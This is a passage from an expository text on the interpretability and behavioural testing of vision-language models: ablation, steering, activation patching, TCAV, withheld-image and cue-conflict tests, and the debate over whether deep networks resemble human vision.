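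Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, removed directions from a vision-language model's activations to test whether the model relies on them to recognise emotions in faces. To get a vector for anger, they averaged the activations at the image positions over many angry faces, subtracted the average over six emotions, and removed from the result the main directions along which neutral images vary. Removing the space spanned by all six emotion vectors from the model's activations impaired emotion recognition substantially more than removing a random space with the same number of dimensions.

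Researchers can also remove whole units. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a captioning model that joined BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Only the matrix connecting them was trained on captioned images. The words closest to the matrix's output fitted the image no better than the words closest to random vectors, so the translation from image to words had to happen inside the language model.

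Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the units responsible for a caption's first noun by multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient of the noun's score. The gradient measures how fast the score changes with the activation, so the product is a quick estimate of how much the noun depends on the unit. One unit responded to horses in pictures and made words such as "horses" and "ponies" more likely in the output. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring units, about 1.4 per cent of those in the relevant layers, lowered the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average. Switching off the same number of random units from those layers made little difference.

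Comparing against random units is a lenient test. The team had picked the other units because they appeared to support that noun in that picture, so some drop was almost guaranteed. A more convincing test would be to find the units using one set of horse photographs, switch them off for another set, and check that the captions stop mentioning the horse but still mention the field.

### Adding a direction

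Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations. Xing and colleagues added their emotion vectors at every image position while three open models with about 8 billion parameters each looked at faces. They set the size of the addition relative to the average length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-VL, on one set of photographs:

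| Vector added | Strength | Change in log-probability of the matching emotion | Average change for the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| From faces | +0.5 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| From faces | +0.1 | +1.66 | −0.33 |
| From faces | −0.5 | −4.69 | +1.21 |
| From written stories | +0.5 | +4.77 | −1.09 |
| Random direction | +0.5 | +0.19 | +0.24 |

An increase of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140. The effect grew with steering strength and reversed when the steering's sign was reversed. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller effects. On a second set of faces, steering Qwen3-VL changed its answer about emotion for 47 per cent of images on average, but its answer about gender for only 2 per cent. Anger and fear vectors also made the model more likely to choose "dangerous" over "safe".

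A large change in log-probability doesn't always change the answer. Adding the disgust vector made "disgust" the model's answer on only 32 of 3,500 images, or about 1 per cent. The vectors for the other five emotions produced the matching answer on between 14 and 60 per cent of images.

In Qwen3-VL, the vectors from written stories had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the face vectors, but steering with them had almost the same effect. Because the story vectors come from text, the effect can't depend entirely on facial features that happen to go with an emotion. But the result also makes it less clear what steering shows about perception. The later layers may respond to any representation of anger, wherever someone inserts it, including ones that a photograph would never produce. Steering shows that the answer can depend on a direction, but the removal experiment is better evidence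 that it depends on these directions when the model processes an image of an ordinary face.

Researchers have also used steering to make a model rely more on visual information. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, which the models sometimes called yellow. They subtracted the average activation for normal pictures from the average for altered ones and added the difference as a steering vector. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, and a version using a learned dictionary of directions raised it by up to 3.8. In InternVL2, the simpler method corrected 16 of 293 answers but made 6 correct answers wrong.

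This steering vector is an average over objects of many colours, so it probably doesn't stand for blue. It might stand for something like "this object has an unusual colour", or even for traces of the image editing. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about how the models represent any particular colour.

### Swapping activations between images

The third procedure, activation patching, runs the model on two images and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, the copied activations carried something that the answer depends on.

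Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a model's run on a picture of a yellow banana into its run on a picture of a blue one, at a layer where the model detectably favoured "blue". They tested nine models, with 100 pictures per model. Copying the activations at every position changed the answer from the colour shown to the object's usual colour for 60 to 84 per cent of pictures.

That figure doesn't show that the chosen layer matters, because the swap would work at any layer. In a standard transformer, each layer works only from the output of the layer before, so replacing every position at one layer in effect switches the model to the other image. The model should then answer as it would for a yellow banana.

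In the partial swaps, copying only the image positions changed 51 to 84 per cent of answers. Copying only the text positions changed at most 2 per cent, and copying only the last position, where the answer begins, changed 0 to 1 per cent. So at that layer, the colour information that decides the answer is still mostly at the image positions.

What a swap tests depends on how the two runs differ. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same wrongly coloured image in both runs and changes only the prompt, which asks the model to rely on the image in one run and on its general knowledge in the other. A swap at the last position tests how the model chooses between the two sources. It can't test whether the model represents the colour, because the colour is the same in both runs.

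### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", changes nothing in the network. It calculates how an output would respond to a tiny step along a direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it with the example of whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The researcher proceeds as follows:

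1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
3. For each zebra picture x, compute the sensitivity of the zebra score y to a small step along v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity.

In symbols, where ∇y is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation h(x) and X is the set of zebra pictures,

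$$S(x) = \nabla y\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

Suppose a network gives each photograph a threat score, and the gradient of that score for the photograph of the man with the knife is (0.1, 0.5, 0.2). If the concept vector is v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46, which is positive. If 80 of 100 photographs of threatening people have positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8.

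Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks that fool the method, describes a version that averages the sensitivities themselves and compares this average with the one for random images.

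A larger problem is that a network can be sensitive to a property without using it. A car's speed is sensitive to its handbrake even on a journey when nobody touches it. Similarly, moving the activation along v might raise a network's threat score even if no real photograph moves it that way. TCAV takes little compute and helps find directions worth testing, but a high score needs support from removal or swapping experiments.

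### What the encoder carries and the language model leaves unused

In a vision-language model, the image encoder may carry information about a property that the language model fails to use. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing six visual tasks, using models that other researchers had built. Each model combines one of four image encoders, its weights left unchanged, with the same language model, Vicuna.

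In one task, the first image has a dot on it and the second has four dots labelled A to D. The model must say which of the four marks the same point of the scene under different lighting or from another angle. For the direct readout, the team compared the encoder's patch vectors at the dots and picked the most similar. For the other method, they asked the whole model in words. They also asked it with a blank image, to see how it would answer without seeing anything. The results for the DINOv2 encoder, in per cent correct, were:

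| Task | Direct readout | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points of the same scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Which picture has the same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Which picture shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

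Fu and colleagues looked for where the information is lost. The direct readout generally kept working on the image vectors inside the language model, although it got worse in the last layer on some tasks. Adding a few trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. When the team trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples, training the language model raised accuracy the most on nearly all the tasks. They conclude that the main bottleneck is how the language model uses the visual information.

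The comparison favours the readout because the researchers specified which patches it should compare and how, whereas the whole model had to find the dots, read their letters and work out what "corresponds" means. Some of the gap may come from difficulty following the question. The prompt training partly addresses this, but a few extra vectors can't give a model the ability to find small letters in an image. The models are also small by current standards, so the numbers may not apply to today's best systems.

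In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six more vision-language models by blurring the part of the image that the question was about. On 83 questions where the blur barely affected Qwen3-VL's output, probes on each model's encoder told blurred from clear images with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the models' answers changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of the questions. On questions where the blur did affect Qwen3-VL's output, the models' answers changed more often, and probe accuracy was also higher, at 86 to 91 per cent.

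Zhang subtracts the percentage of answers that changed from the probe's accuracy at detecting the blur, and reports a gap of about 66 to 71 percentage points. This exaggerates the difference, because a probe that guesses is right 50 per cent of the time, while a model unaffected by the blur changes 0 per cent of its answers. Detecting a blur is also much easier than detecting what the question asks about. And a model may be right to keep its answer. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL was still right about 90 per cent of the time in the fifth of cases where blurring affected it least. The result shows that these answers depended little on the blurred region, but not that the encoder had correct information that the model failed to use.

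Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, give more direct evidence about whether a model uses the visual information it has located. They used the model's own attention to find the relevant part of the image, highlighted that part by selectively masking the image, and asked the question again. Accuracy improved without further training in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, so those models had located useful evidence that they were not fully using.

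Suppose an encoder clearly separates a lunging man from a cook, but the whole model calls both harmless. An accurate report would describe the parts separately, saying that the encoder's activations carry the difference and that the language model doesn't use it to answer this question, though it might use it for a caption. Saying that the model perceives the threat would be misleading, because the rest of the system doesn't use the difference in its answer. It would also be misleading to say that the model can't see the threat, since another program attached to the same encoder might use the difference. If use is a condition on content, the same encoder activations could represent threat in one system and not in another.

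### How interventions mislead

An intervention can disrupt the model so much that it no longer tests how the model processes real images. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time and measures how much of the correct answer returns. No photograph produces vectors like the noisy ones, so the model may process them differently from any photograph. One remedy is to take the changed activations from a second real image, as *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) does with images of a puppy and a goat.

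For steering, the remedy is to measure how far the activation normally moves. In a study of text-only language models, *Social Priors* (2026) measured the natural gap between two conditions along an emotion direction and found that one nominal unit of steering shifted the activations by about 1.9 such gaps, because additions at several layers accumulated. In our toy layer, the gap between knife and spoon is 2.0, so adding 2v to the spoon photograph's activation is a realistic amount. The result is (2, 2.2, 2.1), which has the same value along v as the knife photograph's activation. But the knife photograph's activation is (2, 1, 3), so even a realistic amount can produce a combination that no picture would. Weak steering should at least have the same kind of effect as strong steering, as it did for the emotion vectors.

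The change may also affect more than the intended property. Removing a "threat" direction may mostly remove information about knives. Kim and colleagues found an example of this problem in a concept vector trained on pictures of "CEOs". When they used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector had apparently captured business suits.

The control is to check other properties before and after the intervention, especially those most likely to occur with the intended one. Gender was a fairly easy control for the emotion vectors, and an open mouth or lowered eyebrows would be a harder one. Building the direction from better comparisons also helps. Kim and colleagues suggest training a concept vector against related concepts, such as stripes against dots, instead of against random pictures. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits only one attribute, object or relation in an image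 before swapping activations, so that the swap carries over fewer other differences.

A model may also have a second way to reach the same answer, so that removing something it normally uses has no visible effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found a clear case in the smaller version of Qwen2-VL. Copying the text positions from the yellow banana changed none of the 100 answers, and copying the image positions changed 57, but copying both changed 82. For at least 25 pictures, neither swap was enough alone because the remaining positions still supported "blue". Similarly, Takishita and colleagues found that a language model can make up for a weakened encoder, so damage to the encoder may not show in the answers.

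Researchers can test for backup routes by removing the property at several layers and positions together, then training fresh probes on the later layers to check that it hasn't returned. Wider removals are more likely to do other damage, so it becomes more important to compare them with random removals of the same size.

The hardest error to notice occurs when a change to a layer affects the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. For example, a layer could have two numbers. The first is 1 for threatening photographs and 0 for others, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every photograph, but raising it would make the model answer "threatening". The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) separates the photographs perfectly, with a value of 0.6 for threatening ones and 0 for others. Copying the value along v from a threatening photograph, (1, 0), into a harmless one, (0, 0),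 gives 0.6v = (0.36, 0.48). This raises the second number, so the answer changes. The direction v then appears to be the one the model uses for threat, even though the model never uses this layer to detect threat in a photograph.

Copying the whole activation exposes the error, because the harmless photograph's activation then becomes (1, 0). The second number stays at 0, so the answer doesn't change. An effect is therefore suspect if it appears when a researcher swaps one direction but not when they swap the entire activation at the same place.

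Even swapping whole activations can produce effects that are hard to interpret. In the middle layers of their counting network, Huang and Chang copied the vector for a rectangle from an image with three shapes into an image that contained only the rectangle. The network answered 2, the total in neither image. Huang and Chang suggest that the patch carries a rough trace of the total. The network may also have been responding to a mixture of activations that no single image produces. Swapping patches between images with the same total but different arrangements would help distinguish these explanations, because swapping traces of the same total should not change the answer.

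## Testing what the model sees through its behaviour

Probes and interventions need access to activations, which outsiders rarely have for the strongest commercial models. Outsiders can still show such a model pictures and study its answers, but a right answer may not depend on the picture. A model may answer "yes" to "Is the man with the knife threatening?" because of the picture, because of the word "knife" in the question, or because it answers "yes" to most questions. A good behavioural test includes cases in which those other causes would produce the wrong answer.

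A model's answers depend on all its parts, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part failed. Fu and colleagues found that encoders often contained visual information that the attached language model didn't use. Judged only by its answers, such a model appears to lack that information.

### Four ways of asking

In free description, the researcher asks only what is in the picture. If the model describes a man as threatening, the word did not come from the question. But if it describes only a kitchen, it may have detected the threat and left it out, as many people would. The researcher must also decide whether "tense" or "intense" counts as a mention of threat.

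If a model is asked for ratings, say from 1 to 7, it must give an answer for every picture, and its answers can be compared with people's average ratings. But a rating doesn't show what raised it. A high correlation can also hide a large disagreement. If a model rated everyone exactly two points more threatening than people do, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs.

Forced choice has a known chance level, such as 25 per cent with four options. However, the options supply the vocabulary, so a model that would never produce the word "threatening" unprompted can still pick it as the least bad answer. Models may also be biased towards certain option letters or positions.

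In an odd-one-out task, the researcher gives the model three pictures, and the model picks the one that belongs least. The researcher doesn't have to name a property. If the model is an encoder that produces no text, the researcher can find the two pictures with the most similar vectors and treat the third as the odd one out. Suppose the pictures show a man lunging with a knife, a woman swinging a bottle at someone, and a cook slicing onions. Picking the cook suggests that the model grouped the pictures by threat, but the other two people also both have a raised arm. One choice can't show which property the model used, so the researcher needs many triplets in which grouping by threat and grouping by posture would leave out different pictures.

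### An invented example with knives and spoons

Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 photographs of men lunging with knives, and the model calls 90 of them threatening. The researcher then replaces each knife with a spoon and changes nothing else, and the model calls 85 of the edited photographs threatening. The table below adds two more conditions and a second model. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

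| Picture | Model A says "threatening" | Model B says "threatening" |
|---|---|---|
| Man lunging with a knife | 90% | 90% |
| Same photograph with a spoon | 85% | 85% |
| Same man with the knife, slicing onions | 87% | 12% |
| Plain grey rectangle | 88% | 3% |

The first two rows show that the knife makes little difference to either model's answers, which is evidence that neither model uses "threatening" just to mean "knife". But these rows can't show that the models detect threat. Model A answers "threatening" about equally often whatever the picture shows. Model B distinguishes lunging from slicing, so its answers depend on something in the picture that correlates with threat, but that could be posture.

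A simple summary for yes-or-no questions is H − F, where H is the share of threatening pictures that the model calls threatening and F is the share of harmless pictures that it calls threatening. Comparing the first and third rows gives 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 for model A and 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 for model B. A model that always says yes scores zero, even though it labels every threatening picture correctly.

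Whether the 85 per cent is a mistake depends on the edited pictures. A man lunging at someone with a spoon may still look threatening, in which case the model is right not to change its answer. The researcher therefore needs people to judge the edited pictures too.

The totals also don't show how many individual answers changed. Going from 90 to 85 could mean that five answers went from yes to no and none from no to yes, or that 15 went from yes to no and ten from no to yes. In the second case, either the editing changed three times as many "yes" answers as the totals suggest, or the model is inconsistent. Asking about the unedited photographs twice would help show which. Even five changes in the same direction are weak evidence of an effect. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16.

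### Withholding the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models visual questions in 20 categories without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing, and counted how often the models described visual details without expressing doubt. The models were from 2025 and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they described non-existent pictures more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. A detailed description is therefore poor evidence that a model has seen anything.

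The team also ran four models on six widely used benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with the images and 45 per cent without them on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. It has kept 75 per cent of its accuracy, but only 57 per cent of its accuracy above chance (20 of 35 points).

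Still, the question text in some of these benchmarks clearly contains clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

The multimodal models may still use X-rays when they have them, just as someone who can identify a soup by smell while blindfolded may normally identify it by sight. *Mirage Probes* (2026) accepts that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image. It labels answers by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and treats the label as a proxy for that reliance.

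A stricter control is to show the wrong picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the right image with a blank one and with a wrong image of the same kind. An ordinary model answers in all three cases. After being trained to decline, the model stopped answering about blank images, but it still sometimes answered about wrong images of the same kind and began to refuse some valid ones. For our photograph, the equivalent would be a picture of a different man in a different kitchen, without a knife. If the model still describes a knife, it is not relying on what that picture shows.

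How the researcher withholds the image also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell markedly when they told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess. Benchmark designers often use instructed guessing to find questions that don't need the picture, but this method will miss questions that the same model could answer without the picture if it behaved as though the picture were there.

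### Setting two cues against each other

In ordinary photographs, a cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so correct answers don't show which of them a network uses. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People go by shape and say "cat", while networks often go by texture. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) cites this as a basic difference between people and networks.

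This claim is no longer true of networks in general. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) cites newer networks whose preference for shape is similar to people's. The test also shows only which cue determines the network's answer. A network that answers "elephant" may represent the cat's outline well but give it less weight than the texture.

More recent tests use pictures that contradict general knowledge, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did with blue bananas. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) altered pictures of familiar subjects, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg. When asked to count the parts that had been changed, such as the puma's legs, the models were right 17.05 per cent of the time, and about three quarters of their answers matched what is normally true of the subject.

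In a follow-up, five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They correctly said "yes" to all the original pictures, but said "no" to only 25.11 per cent of the altered ones (20.63 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Because they never said "no" to an original, some of their answers did depend on the extra leg, so the paper's conclusion that the models can't tell the two apart is too strong. *CounterCount* (2026) uses the same kind of conflict with parts such as ears and wheels, and attributes the errors to visual evidence that the model has but doesn't use enough. A researcher could support that explanation over poor counting by comparing pumas with invented creatures that have no usual number of legs.

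Familiar optical illusions create a similar conflict. A model that has read about an illusion in which two equal lines look unequal can answer "the same" without comparing the lines. If someone lengthens one of them, the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) measured how much accuracy fell when classic illusions were altered, and divided this by the fall for control pictures. The ratio was 1.97 for GPT-5 and 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that both relied partly on memory.

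Low ratios are harder to interpret. The paper takes a ratio of 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B as a sign of weak basic vision, but elsewhere takes a ratio of 0.23 as confirmation that the model relies on perception first. Without the accuracy scores it is calculated from, a low ratio is consistent with either interpretation.

### Rewording the question and reversing the answers

If a model describes a man as threatening, its answer should be no when asked whether he is harmless. If it answers yes to both questions, its answers reflect a habit of answering yes rather than anything about the man. If the options are "A: threatening, B: harmless", the researcher should ask again with the labels swapped. A model that always picks A would then score 50 per cent across both orders, even if every man in the pictures is threatening.

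Rewording can also change which evidence is relevant. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, note that a model can answer "What is the category of this image?" from either shape or texture, but that adding "based on its texture" rules out shape. So when two wordings produce different answers, the researcher must first check that they mean the same thing.

Their own test avoids clues in the wording by using the same question and the same five options for every picture. The pictures are computer-generated patterns that differ in topology, the properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether the parts of a figure are connected. Small patches of a pattern don't reveal the answer, so a model has to take in the whole pattern. Options B, C and D are each correct for 100 pictures, while A and E are never correct. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and always choosing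 C would score 33.3 per cent.

At the easiest level, accuracy ranged from 12 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 33.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's mix of answers was nearly the same for all three kinds of picture, which is better evidence of failure than these scores because it shows that the image had almost no effect on which letter the model chose.

Zhou and colleagues also observe that the stronger reasoning models in each family scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with vision. Their data don't really support this. If a model's answers don't depend on the picture, its accuracy depends only on how often it picks A or E. o3 scored lowest because it strongly preferred A, so its score can't be used to compare its vision with GPT-4o's.

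The failure could also come from the unusual question or the coarse pictures, which were 29 by 29 pixels. The test covered models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result may not hold for their successors.

### Tests from the clinic and the laboratory

Psychologists have tests that measure different visual abilities separately, with scores from healthy adults for comparison. In late 2024, researchers gave 51 of these tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Clinicians use 29 of them, and the other 22 come from experimental psychology. Most of the tests used pictures that were unlikely to have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had generated them or scanned them from clinical batteries that were not available online.

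The models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects but did much worse at comparing lengths and orientations, matching shapes and dealing with overlapping objects. GPT-4o and Claude scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 18 of the 50 tests with the data needed for this comparison, and Gemini did so on 16. A clinician would call such a score a significant deficit in a patient. But on tests where nearly all healthy people score almost perfectly, the standard deviation is tiny, so a few mistakes can put a model below that threshold.

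The pattern is informative because it is so unlike what we would expect of a person. We would normally assume that somebody who can name a drawing of a kettle can also say which of two lines is longer, but in a model one ability doesn't guarantee the other. A patient's pattern of deficits can also help locate damage in the brain, since clinicians know a good deal about how human vision is organised. The same pattern in a model may come from an encoder that loses line lengths or from a language model that doesn't use them.

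More recent models still fail at some things that people find easy, although it is hard to say how many. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 short questions about pictures, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of eight models, with 65.6 per cent. It scored 83.4 per cent on fine distinctions between similar things but only 27.5 per cent on counting, where no other model did better. These scores are generous in one way, since a question counts as solved if any of a model's three attempts is right.

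But Su and colleagues kept only questions that people answered unanimously, then removed those that models had already mastered, which made a large gap between people and models almost inevitable. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6 per cent therefore shows that it still fails many easy questions, not that it fails a third of everyday visual questions. The scores by category show where these failures are concentrated.

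Another approach is to test whether models make the same mistakes as people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, did this with 45 models and four tasks based on Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group parts into wholes. They used published answers from earlier experiments with people. In one task, models and ten people had to name the object in a filled-in silhouette from 16 options. The measure of shared mistakes is error consistency:

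$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the share of pictures on which the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and people are right 80 per cent of the time, c<sub>exp</sub> is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent. If c<sub>obs</sub> is 80 per cent, κ is 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.23.

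On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, shared people's mistakes as much as people share one another's. The other 30 typically reached about 78 per cent of that level. Among the encoders, CLIP was about as accurate as people and had a nearly human pattern of mistakes, while the similar SigLIP was more accurate but its mistakes were much less human. With only 80 test silhouettes, the exact rankings are uncertain, but higher accuracy clearly does not always come with a more human pattern of mistakes.

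Resemblance to humans on one task also only weakly predicted resemblance on another. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so it makes little sense to call a model "human-like" in general. The tasks also don't always isolate the principle they are supposed to test. Athreya and Malladi use silhouettes to test closure, the tendency to complete unfinished shapes, but a filled silhouette has no gaps to complete.

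None of the seven small open vision-language models beat simple position-guessing when picking the odd object out of three, although encoders did far better. This gap suggests that information is lost between the encoder and the answer, but the task format may explain some of the failure. The encoders received the three pictures separately, while the vision-language models had to find them in a numbered montage and reply with a number.

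### The argument that good scores don't show human-like vision

Many researchers have called deep networks the best available models of human vision, because the networks recognise objects well and their activations predict human behaviour and brain recordings. Bowers and colleagues think this evidence can't support the claim. They first point out that one system can predict another perfectly while working quite differently, as a digital clock predicts the time shown on a mechanical one.

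They back this up with an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues. The experimenters added a small patch of pixels to photographs, whose position depended on the object's category, and trained a network on these images, which came to rely on the patches. They then used a standard method to compare the network with neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They measured how much the network's activations differed between each pair of images, did the same for the neural recordings, and correlated the two sets of differences. When categories that the monkey's brain treated as similar had patches close together, the network matched the neurons as well as one trained on a large collection of normal photographs, even though it was sorting pictures by patches that meant nothing to the monkey.

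This is the same problem as with the knife and the threat. Adding more pictures of the same sort makes the correlation more precise but doesn't remove the confound. Bowers and colleagues therefore want controlled experiments that change one property at a time and could show that a claim of similarity is false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about their work, states the principle that data fitting a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was very unlikely to reveal the claim's flaws.

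Bowers and colleagues reviewed controlled experiments and found that networks reproduced almost none of the main findings about human vision. Wichmann and colleagues accept many of these failures but think they reflect networks at one point in time. For example, networks once did badly on distorted pictures, but some now match or outperform people on many kinds of distortion. Wichmann and colleagues also think it unfair to criticise only networks for failing tests that no other model able to process photographs has passed, and they argue that a good model should both predict and explain.

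Martin Schrimpf, whose work on the Brain-Score benchmark is one of the critics' targets, objects with his co-authors that the critics dispute the networks' leading position without producing alternatives, and that they avoid public benchmarks. The first charge is only partly fair, because Bowers and colleagues describe a network that explains several experimental findings, built on an older theory that people recognise objects by their component parts. But the network can't process photographs, so nobody can score it on a benchmark made of them. In their reply to the commentaries, the critics denied wanting to abandon deep networks and said they were building a public set of controlled tests. The 22 laboratory tests given to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini came from that set.

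The hope that better networks will come to resemble us has had mixed support since then. Linsley, Feng and Serre's *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared hundreds of networks. Up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks also predicted the activity of monkey neurons better. Above that, they predicted it less well. Bowers and colleagues distrust this kind of correlation, but a second measure also showed a divergence. People marked the parts of pictures that they found useful for recognising the object, and the most accurate networks relied on different parts, sometimes including backgrounds and watermarks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the networks' decisions became more like people's and the networks predicted the neurons' activity better. So the divergence seems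 to come from how developers train networks rather than from a limit on what networks can learn.

Bowers and colleagues seem right on the central point. A high score or correlation can suggest that a network sees as people do, but it can't establish this if a confound would produce the same result. Wichmann and colleagues are right that a list of failures goes out of date. For example, the silhouette results show that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, resembles people on one narrow measure.

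### What shared mistakes show

A teacher learns little about whether two students worked together from their matching correct answers, since both may simply have known the material, but has more reason to suspect it if they make the same odd mistakes. Similarly, a network and a person may both recognise a kettle simply because it is one, but if they both mistake the same silhouette for a teapot, one plausible explanation is that they process shape in a similar way.

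A model and a person may make the same mistakes for other reasons. Some silhouettes would mislead almost any system, so the researcher should check whether networks with very different designs make the same mistakes. A model may also have learned people's mistakes from text, as it could with a famous illusion. Testing with new pictures guards against this, particularly if they produce an illusion that nobody has described. Shared mistakes that remain after these checks are good evidence that the model and people process pictures in similar ways, at least for that task.

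If a network doesn't share our mistakes, that isn't evidence that it fails to perceive. A colour-blind person confuses colours that most people can tell apart, and still sees. Bees respond to flowers' ultraviolet patterns, which are invisible to us. A state with perceptual content can be wrong about the scene, but it needn't be wrong where we are. If we required human-like mistakes, a network that recognised knives better than people do would fail the test partly because it made too few mistakes.

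Looking threatening to most people is an exception, because people's judgements determine who has this property. A model that consistently disagrees with those judgements is wrong about the property, even if it is better than people at predicting who will attack.

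## Judging claims about social and evaluative properties

If a model reports that a man is holding a knife, anyone can check by looking at his hand. Many social properties can't be checked this way. People judge a man's trustworthiness from a photograph of his face, but the photograph doesn't show whether he keeps his promises. Beauty and hostility may involve no fact beyond how people respond. Researchers therefore use people's ratings as the standard, so a high score means that the model's outputs match those ratings.

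People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can match their judgments. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to label the race or ethnicity that people in web images appear to have. Two annotators then labelled 648 images. Corrected for chance, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.654, and their average agreement with the classifier was 0.638. On average, then, the classifier agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with each other. To agree much more with one of them, it would have had to learn that person's particular opinions.

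### Detecting, predicting and evaluating

"The model perceives the man as threatening" can mean at least three things.

| Claim | In the case of the photograph | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects threat | A state in the model responds to what makes the man threatening, and is in error if it is high for a harmless man | The state stays high when the man slices onions instead of lunging |
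| The model predicts what people would say | The model's rating is close to the rating people would give | Its ratings don't match those of new raters on new pictures |
| The model evaluates the scene | The model applies some standard of its own, by which the scene is dangerous or bad | Its verdict only ever repeats its estimate of what most people think |

A cinema manager who recognises a film poster may correctly predict that audiences will find it frightening, because she remembers how they reacted to the film, but she needn't have detected anything frightening in the poster. A paediatrician may know which masks scare toddlers and find none of them scary herself. She detects the property and predicts the reaction without sharing the toddlers' evaluation.

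If the property is looking threatening to most people, the first two claims are nearly the same, because people's reactions determine who has the property. The claims still differ about how the model arrives at its answer. For instance, Conwell and colleagues' beauty probes predicted average ratings well, but this didn't show whether the networks represented beauty or only things that people tend to find beautiful.

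### A comparison on 138 social features

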